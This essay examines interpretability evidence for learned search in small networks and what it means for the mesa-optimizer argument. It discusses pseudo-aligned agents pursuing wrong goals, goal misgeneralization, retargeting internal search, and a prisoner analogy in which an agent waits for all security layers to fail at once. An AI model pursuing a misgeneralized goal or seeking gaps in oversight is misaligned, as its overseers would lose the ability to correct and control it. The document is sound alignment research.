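Von Oswald and colleagues worked out weights that would perform a step of gradient descent, then looked for the same pattern in trained networks. This hypothesis could have failed in many ways, but single-layer networks matched it convincingly. In deeper networks the match was less direct. A compressed formula reproduced the trained network with 16 numbers per attention head instead of 3,200, but the team could not connect it exactly to the algorithm they had proposed. The evidence for deeper networks rests more on probe results and similar error curves, which another algorithm might also produce.

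Starting from the network avoids guessing, but it introduces other choices. In Saparov and colleagues' reconstruction, if no attention operation in the last layer passes the importance threshold, the method keeps those with the largest effect. Because this step always selects some operations, the comparison with an untrained network is essential.

Taufeeque and colleagues also read the network's own channels before describing the algorithm. They think their edits worked better than probe-based ones because the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The channel labels still depend on human judgment, and a pattern nobody recognises stays unlabelled. It seems best to reconstruct what one can, then use the reconstruction to make a specific prediction about an intervention that was not used to build it.

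*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) tries to define planning without naming an algorithm. An internal feature must promote a particular later token, and suppressing the feature must change the next token and at least one token in between, and remove the later token from the output. In one example that the paper counts as planning, Google's small Gemma-2-2B model wrote code to sort pairs by their second element. A feature for the later token "1", which selects that element, was active before the model wrote a comma. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the "1" never appeared.

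When the same model was given the "grab it" couplet, on which Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhyme, it ended the line with "habit", but no feature met both requirements. The features for "habit" mattered only at the last word, so Nainani and colleagues call this improvisation. They also allow a verdict of "can't say" when the later token already appears in the prompt or when suppressing the feature produces nonsense. This caution makes sense for ordinary text, but a path-finding transformer receives every vertex in its prompt, so the verdict would always be "can't say", even for a network that traces the entire route.

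The criteria in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* handle that case better. They require both forward and backward planning, so the represented token must also shape the words that lead up to it. A model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "The capital of Texas", but this doesn't show that it planned the word "is", which would come next whatever the capital was. But when Qwen-3 14B completes "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" help it write "an" instead of "a". Suppressing them made "an" less likely. The effect was much weaker when the researchers changed these features while holding the model's other features fixed, so the planned word seems to act partly through other features that prepare for the article. The tree-solving transformer would probably meet these criteria too, since changing the goal changes the first step as well as the last.

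Both sets of criteria are useful for identifying steps chosen for the sake of a later result, and neither assumes breadth-first search or any other procedure. But a model could meet them with only one goal and one way of reaching it, because neither set requires the model to have considered another word or route. To establish search in a stricter sense, researchers would also have to show that the model considered an alternative, and that making the alternative better would have changed its choice.

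### When the explanation covers only part of the network

Saying that a network "implements" an algorithm can mean that its weights contain the computation, that some of its outputs depend on that computation, or that the algorithm accounts for nearly everything the network does on a given kind of input. The interventions support the second claim for all four procedures, at least in outline. The third claim has much less support. The best evidence for it is from the tree-solving transformer on paths of up to five edges, with the edges listed in backward order. On longer paths, Brinkmann and colleagues recovered most of the performance only when they left the merging and the heuristic out of the test.

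The other accounts also leave something out. The test for set merging discards operations that fit neither of its categories. In the Sokoban network, 21 channels have no label, and erasing the memory of the channels outside the plan still lowers performance. Nainani and colleagues look for planning in a circuit that has to account for only 60% of the model's prediction, so a planning feature could lie outside the circuit.

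In two of the networks, these gaps seem to be concentrated on difficult inputs, which makes them matter more than if they were spread evenly. The tree-solving transformer falls back on its heuristic when a path is too long to climb. In chess, Sandmann and colleagues found that 57% of the forgotten puzzles in a general collection involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones. In their larger set of forgotten puzzles, 45.6% of the solutions ended in checkmate. About half of those mates took only two moves by the winning side, so any reliable search of that depth would have found and played them.

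An average score can therefore overstate how well an algorithm predicts a network's behaviour. If researchers found an objective inside the Sokoban or chess network's planning mechanism, it would help predict the output when that mechanism controls it. On difficult or unfamiliar inputs, a fallback rule or a general preference might control the output instead, and changing the objective might then have little effect.

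## What the argument about mesa-optimizers needs from the mechanism

The argument about mesa-optimizers assumes that an internal objective does control what a model does, even in unfamiliar situations. Hubinger and colleagues do not set it out as a numbered argument, but it rests on four premises:

1. Training on varied tasks favours models that search.
2. A model that searches has an objective.
3. That objective can differ from the training objective.
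4. Search makes the model good at pursuing its objective in new situations.

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to reach doors in mazes. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. If a later maze has blue doors and a few other red objects, an agent that learned to reach red things will navigate skilfully to the wrong place. They call such an agent pseudo-aligned, and they call the task of preventing this mismatch the inner alignment problem.

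Each premise of the argument relies on a different property of search. Search works out an answer for each new problem, chooses by some standard, holds that standard inside the model, where training shapes it only indirectly, and keeps working when the problem changes. A learned procedure may have only some of these properties.

### Variety in the training tasks

A few fixed rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so training has no reason to produce a search there. Hubinger and colleagues expect more varied tasks to change this, because training has to prepare for every situation at once, while a search only has to solve the one at hand. Their toy model measures the work of finding a good policy in bits. Training has P bits to spend on N situations, each of which needs a different policy. It can spend f(x) of them on building a search that contributes x bits in every situation,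 and it divides the rest among the situations. Each situation then gets

(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits. Suppose that P is 1,000 and f(x) is 10x². With a single situation, the best x is 0.05, so training does practically all the work in advance. With 100 situations, the best x is 5, which gives each one 12.5 bits compared with 10 if there is no search. With 1,000 situations, training should spend everything on the search, and each situation gets 10 bits instead of 1.

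Another argument for expecting mesa-optimizers is based on compression. A list of every turn in a long maze takes up more space than a short program that can solve any maze. If training favours compact solutions, it may therefore produce a general maze-solver even when the training data contains only one maze.

The path-finding transformers support part of this. Almost every graph they receive is new, and they learned to work out each route instead of memorising answers. But the variety did not make the tree-solving transformer compare options, because there is only one way to climb the tree from the goal. It seems that varied problems favour general procedures, of which searching among candidates is only one kind.

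### The cost of searching

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* objects that these arguments ignore how much computation a search takes. Programmers like short programs because their own time is worth more than the computer's. Bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens to be in order, may be the shortest sorting program, but it is useless in practice. Training a network, by contrast, adjusts a computation of fixed size, for example one with at most 50 serial steps and 100 million multiplications and additions in each. Computation used for search can't be used to improve the policy. Vendrov therefore expects training to produce something more like a diffuse bundle of heuristics. He does not think human evolution counts against this view, because a brain has to grow from a comparatively small genome, which creates a pressure for short descriptions that current training lacks.

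He allows an exception for domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomised mazes. If there are no shortcuts, search is efficient compared with the alternatives, and a preference for simplicity could lead training to favour it.

Most of the evidence for learned search-like procedures comes from domains of this kind, partly because researchers chose tasks that require looking ahead. Saparov and colleagues built their training graphs to remove shortcuts, and their network learned to merge reachable sets. When Ye and colleagues left a shortcut in the training data, their networks learned to count edges. Vendrov's account would predict both results. They show that gradient descent can find a general procedure when nothing easier works, but we can infer little from tasks chosen this way about how often this happens in ordinary training.

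The objection that search takes too much computation also helps explain the form of these procedures. Reachable-set merging performs many operations in parallel to reduce the number of serial steps, and the backward climb in trees never visits a wrong branch. The Sokoban network, which can run its layers more than once, shows the clearest competition between alternatives. This fits Hubinger and colleagues' suggestion that the ability to store and reuse intermediate results would make mesa-optimizers more likely, although the Sokoban network also differs from the transformers in its task and training.

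Chess is a harder case for "Risks from Learned Optimization", which suggested in 2019 that a network without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well. Leela's policy network plays well, but so far researchers have found look-ahead along only one or two lines in selected puzzles, which is much less than a tree.

### Predictions about clean algorithms

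Hobbhahn and Peigné turned a similar view into predictions in *Clarifying mesa-optimization* (2023). They expected networks to use a messy stack of heuristics with elements of search rather than a "clean" algorithm, meaning one that is easy to write as a short Python program or that applies the same simple step repeatedly. They reasoned that a network without loops would need a separate copy of the step in every layer, which seemed a waste of space.

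Their main example was the knapsack problem, in which one picks items to get the most value without exceeding a weight limit. The standard solution by dynamic programming fills in a table one item at a time:

best(i, c) = max( best(i − 1, c), best(i − 1, c − wᵢ) + vᵢ ).

Here best(i, c) is the highest value available from the first i items with capacity c, and wᵢ and vᵢ are the weight and value of item i. The second option applies only if item i fits. Suppose the capacity is 5 and the items have weights 2, 3 and 4 and values 3, 4 and 6. The table gives 7, from the first two items. A simple heuristic, repeatedly taking the most valuable item that still fits, gives only 6. Hobbhahn and Peigné predicted that a network trained on small knapsack problems would not rediscover this method or the recursive one, and they made similar predictions for mazes and chess.

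A commenter disagreed, expecting a network to learn the table method if it had more layers than the largest weight. One of the two replied elsewhere in the discussion that he had already trained small networks on optimization problems but had not found time to interpret them. The knapsack prediction still seems to lack a direct test. *KNARsack* (2025) trains networks to solve knapsack problems with dynamic programming, but it supplies the table entries as training targets. It uses one model to fill in the table and another to read off the solution, because a combined version was too unstable to train. This shows that networks can learn the method from examples of its steps, but not whether they would find it without them.

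The clearest evidence against the predictions comes from Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*. A 2-SAT formula is a list of conditions such as "x₀ is true or x₂ is false", and the task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false meets them all. Their two-layer transformer was right on 99.76% of test formulas with ten conditions and up to five variables. They concluded that its first layer reads the formula one condition at a time and its second layer tries the possible assignments. Five variables have only 32 assignments, so a network can check them in parallel. This is about as clean as an algorithm can be, although a faster one exists for 2-SAT. Checking every assignment would not scale, because 50 variables have about 10¹⁵ of them.

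Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained GPT-2-style language models on artificial grammars. The grammars produce locally ambiguous strings of up to 729 symbols, so parsing them generally takes dynamic programming, which builds the analysis of a long stretch from those of shorter ones. Probes recovered the grammatical structure from the activations almost perfectly, and attention linked the ends of neighbouring stretches much as dynamic programming would. Allen-Zhu and Li call the procedure "dynamic programming-like", which is about the strongest claim that probes and attention patterns can support.

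Other evidence favours the predictions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers* (2025) examined a transformer that plans short round trips through 100 points. It found features for points on the outer boundary, dense clusters and divisions between regions. These seem more like parts of geometric heuristics than steps of an exact algorithm. However, *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) points out that the earlier work on such solvers, including this study, is all correlational, so none of it shows that a particular feature causes a particular routing decision.

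| Problem | Learned procedure | Prediction of messy heuristics |
|---|---|---|
| Paths in trees | The same lookup in successive layers, plus a heuristic for long paths | Mostly wrong |
| Paths in directed graphs | Set merging, with some merges smaller than they could be | Partly right |
| 2-SAT with five variables | Trying every assignment | Wrong |
| Artificial grammars | Something like dynamic programming | Probably wrong |
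| Round trips | Geometric features | Probably right |
| Chess | Specialised look-ahead that other preferences can override | Mostly right |
| Knapsack | Unknown | Untested |

The table leaves out Sokoban because Hobbhahn and Peigné said that more recurrent architectures would require rethinking their arguments. Their predictions have done rather badly on small formal problems. The tree-solving transformer learned copies of the same step at several depths, which they considered wasteful. The predictions have done better on chess, which is closer to the open-ended problems they cared about. They also warned that findings from toy models might not carry over to large ones, and none of these results refutes that.

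### An objective of its own

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they are assuming a model that searches has an objective. They think search provides enough structure to expect a coherent objective, but they are unsure whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

The path-finding transformers show that a network can search without having a persistent goal of its own. Their goal changes with each prompt, and nothing in the reconstructed circuits favours one vertex over another between prompts. The 2-SAT transformer goes further in one respect, because it evaluates many candidates, but it only reports whether one of them works. It does not act on the result or prefer formulas that have a solution.

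The argument about mesa-optimizers depends on an objective that persists from one situation to the next and that the user did not supply. "Reach whichever vertex the prompt names" is a fair description of what the tree-solving transformer does on every input, and one could call it a standing objective of these networks. But the user completes it each time by naming the vertex, so it is not the kind of objective the argument depends on.

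Another reply is that a search procedure of this kind could serve a larger system that does have objectives. In the discussion of Wentworth's essay *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah distinguishes a system that is itself a search with a fixed goal built in from one that contains a search as a subroutine, which the rest of the system repeatedly gives new subgoals. Shah asks what the mesa-objective of the second system would even be. Wentworth answers that the subroutine can call itself on smaller problems, so the relevant goal is that of the outermost call.

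If Wentworth is right, researchers could fully understand a subroutine like set merging and still know nothing about the goal it serves in the system. They would need to find the part that sets the outermost goal, which may work quite differently. The path-finding transformers have no such part, because the prompt sets their goal. The Sokoban network comes closer to having one, because the game has the same aim in every level and training could build that aim into the weights.

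### The Sokoban network as a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues claim that their network settles whether mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. They call it a "model organism" of mesa-optimization, a simple example that others can study.

The claim has considerable support. An appendix to the paper lists what a search algorithm needs: a representation of states, a model of which states follow from which, a rule for what to explore next, and a value function that picks the final plan. The network has a rough counterpart to each: its path channels, its extension kernels, its larger weights for going straight, and the competition between directions. It learned all of these from rewards and uses them to choose its moves. Of the networks discussed here, it comes closest to being a mesa-optimizer in the ordinary sense.

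It is less clear that this mesa-optimizer has a different objective from the one it was trained on. The training reward is +10 for solving a level, +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off and −0.1 for every move. Solving a level with four boxes earns 14 before move penalties. The path activations reflect the value of reaching a target but not the penalty for the moves needed to get there. In the experiment where the network chose the longer of two routes, the extra pushes lost it about 4% of the reward for a four-box level.

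On one reading, the theory predicts this. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training can reduce the computation a model needs by giving it a proxy, which usually goes together with the training objective but is easier to compute. People avoid pain, for example, without working out how an injury would affect their chances of having children. The Sokoban network uses "connects first" as a proxy for "costs least".

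But the same behaviour could come from a flaw in the search. Suppose someone interrupts a breadth-first search and adds to its queue a vertex that is on a long detour, one step from the goal. The search may return the detour, although its objective hasn't changed. Taufeeque and colleagues' experiment has a similar weakness, because they wrote most of both routes into the activations before the network started. Breadth-first search doesn't measure length either, yet people describe it as looking for shortest paths. Whether a preference for short routes belongs to the objective or the procedure therefore depends partly on how we choose to describe the search.

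Either way, the difference is not enough to support the argument. An agent that reaches red objects instead of doors brings about a different outcome, while the Sokoban network still pushes its boxes onto the targets but sometimes takes longer. A more telling experiment, modeled on the one with doors, would be to train a network on levels where, for example, every target is next to a wall, then move the targets into the open and see whether the network still pushes boxes to the wall.

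*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the first experiments in which agents kept their skills in a new environment but pursued the wrong goal. Such an agent might still avoid obstacles while heading for the wrong place. This is good evidence that a learned goal can differ from the training objective, but it is evidence about behaviour and does not depend on whether the agents search. In the Sokoban work, the planner is well understood, but the mismatch between goal and objective is trivial.

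### How far the competence extends

If a model fails completely in a new situation, its objective matters little. Hubinger and colleagues' argument therefore requires the model to stay competent when its environment changes. They expect search to make this possible because search finds the best action for each case separately.

A textbook search can handle a larger problem if it has more time and memory. The learned procedures in the earlier experiments are more limited. The climb in trees stops when the network runs out of layers, set merging fails on lookaheads not much longer than those in its training data, and the Sokoban network's plans fade after 10 to 15 squares on a 40-by-40 board.

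These limits concern problem size, but the mismatch in the argument need not involve larger problems. A maze with blue doors can be just as small as one with red doors. The learned procedures almost always succeed on new problems of a familiar size, so a network like this could competently pursue a wrong objective as long as the new situation stayed within that range. The limits do count against the idea that a model that has learned to search can plan at any scale.

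They also apply to what a network computes internally, in a single pass or a few moves. A language model that writes out intermediate steps, or stores them in a memory, can combine many short computations into a long plan. Each step of a written plan could rely on a bounded procedure like the ones above. Hobbhahn and Peigné place such systems on a scale of concern. Powerful language models that reason step by step are at the lower end, those that also have a powerful memory are in the middle, and an AI that simulates large parts of the world and picks the plan that scores best is at the top. Taufeeque and colleagues note that modern AI agents appear to reason, but consider it unresolved whether they internally optimize for a goal.

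### Misgeneralisation without search

Some researchers conclude that the argument should not depend on search. *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* describes a simple network trained in an environment with keys and chests, where going to the nearest key is a good proxy for earning reward. The network might follow a wall until it sees a key, then go to it. It doesn't search in any interesting sense, but it could keep collecting keys competently in an environment with more than it needs. The essay proposes worrying instead about "malign generalization", which is any case where a trained system does something so bad in a new situation that we would rather it had failed completely.

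A follow-up, *Malign generalization without internal search*, gives a fuller example, a spacecraft that learns to land on red pads. Its program is a list of cases. If red ground is to the left, it runs the left thruster at 45% and the right at 50%, and if red ground is to the right, it does the reverse. If red ground is directly below, it runs both at 35%. Given a blue landing pad and a red crater, it steers into the crater. The essay argues that such an agent could become highly capable if each case called a complicated subroutine, such as proving a theorem. Some of these subroutines might search, but the mistake would still be in the list of cases.

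In the comments, Evan Hubinger replies that this is optimization with an objective made of several pieces, which researchers could still read fairly easily. The essay's author answers with the example of a person instructed to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. One can invent an objective function that fits this person's behavior, but it explains nothing that the instructions don't. Hubinger's other reply seems stronger. He accepts that simple agents can go wrong without searching, but he thinks, with some uncertainty, that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk need optimization. Another commenter asks why humans evolved to search over actions if bundles of heuristics would have worked as well.

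When Ye and colleagues' small transformers relied on counting edges, they scored close to zero on graphs made of two chains. The heuristic stopped working; it did not lead them to pursue a different goal competently. Networks with a general procedure did much better on unfamiliar graphs. That supports Hubinger to a degree, but the backward climb shows that a general procedure need not compare candidates. Competence may depend on working out the answer from the details of each case, whether or not one calls this search.

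Later work has also dropped the requirement. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) explicitly avoids the structural assumptions of the 2019 paper, and its examples include a language model learning a task from a few demonstrations in its prompt.

One of the 2019 paper's co-authors makes a similar concession in the discussion of *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*. He is happy to give up the claim that agents are well described as optimizers, but he wants to keep the claim that an agent's own goals generally differ from the reward that shaped it, whatever the right account of goals turns out to be. In the same discussion, Shah sorts the worries by how much they assume, from a model that goes wrong in any way at all to one that contains an explicit search, a world model and a utility function. He thinks people should mostly worry about a case in between, in which it makes sense to describe the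 model as pursuing a goal, but the wrong one.

However, a definition based on behaviour instead of search describes what a failure looks like but gives researchers little to look for inside a model before the failure happens. The co-author expects that solutions will need a more specific theory of how agents work, even if mesa-optimization is the wrong one.

The argument may also hold for a model that searches only some of the time. A commenter compares three prisoners. Alice thinks about nothing but escape, Carol never plans one but would walk through an open door, and Bob behaves like Carol for 23 hours a day and works on escaping for one. Bob mostly resembles Carol, but to a prison architect he is much more like Alice. Five independent security layers that each work 90% of the time will hold Carol 99.999% of the time, while Bob will look for a moment when all five fail together. If this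 is right, showing that heuristics explain most of a network's behaviour would not be reassuring. The important question would be what produces the rest, and current explanations of small networks often leave some behaviour unexplained, particularly on difficult inputs.

### Finding and retargeting the search

If a model does have a separate search, researchers might be able to correct its goal directly. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes finding the model's internal concept for something we want it to pursue, such as the user's intention, then finding its search process and making that concept the goal of the search. Wentworth argues that this would eliminate the inner alignment problem, because researchers would set the internal objective themselves. They would still have to choose the right objective, and he does not consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence.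 The proposal assumes that the model has usable concepts and that its search can accept a new goal.

Shah doubts the second assumption. A model limited to 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans, so most of the work must go into deciding which plans to consider. If the model has only ever had one goal, training will probably give it heuristics for this that are specific to that goal. Another commenter gives the example of Stockfish, a chess engine that combines search with specialised heuristics for winning. If its goal were instead to keep as many pawns as possible, the search would still run, but its heuristics and tables of solved endgames would be of little use. Wentworth replies that many heuristics, such as straight-line distance in a maze, depend on the environment and not on the goal.

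Both of them seem partly right, judging by the learned procedures, depending on how the goal varied in training. The path-finding transformers had a new goal in every problem, so they had to keep the goal separate from the rest of the computation. In the tree-solving transformer, replacing the stored copy of the goal should be enough to redirect the climb, without changing the subpaths at the register tokens. On long paths, however, the heuristic in the last layers might move the answer away from the new goal, since it depends little on the goal.

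The aim of Sokoban never changed during training, and retargeting that network looks harder. Moving a target would require changing more than the channels that mark it. The encoder starts routes directly from the image of the board, and both the encoder and the marking channels send signals that stop a route at a target. Editing only one of them could leave the network with two conflicting targets. Changing the aim itself, for example to keeping boxes away from the targets, might require new kernels throughout, because the existing ones connect boxes to targets.

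Even a successful edit to the chess network's look-ahead might not change its move. Sandmann and colleagues found puzzles in which the network identifies the right move and then plays a safer one. In such cases, the edit would have little effect unless researchers also addressed the preference for safer moves.

Researchers can therefore change a goal without recognising the procedure as breadth-first search or any other familiar algorithm, as long as the procedure controls the output and they can find every place where the goal enters it. The risk is that they will look for a self-contained module with a queue or a tree, find none, and wrongly conclude that there is nothing to retarget.

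If the assumption fails and a model has no retargetable search, Wentworth suggests, the model might not be very dangerous. That is reassuring only if dangerous capabilities require search, which critics of the mesa-optimizer argument dispute. Shah prefers methods that still help when interpretability tools are poor. In a debate between two AI systems, for instance, one could point out that the other is thinking about making pathogens, even if neither could identify a complete search process.
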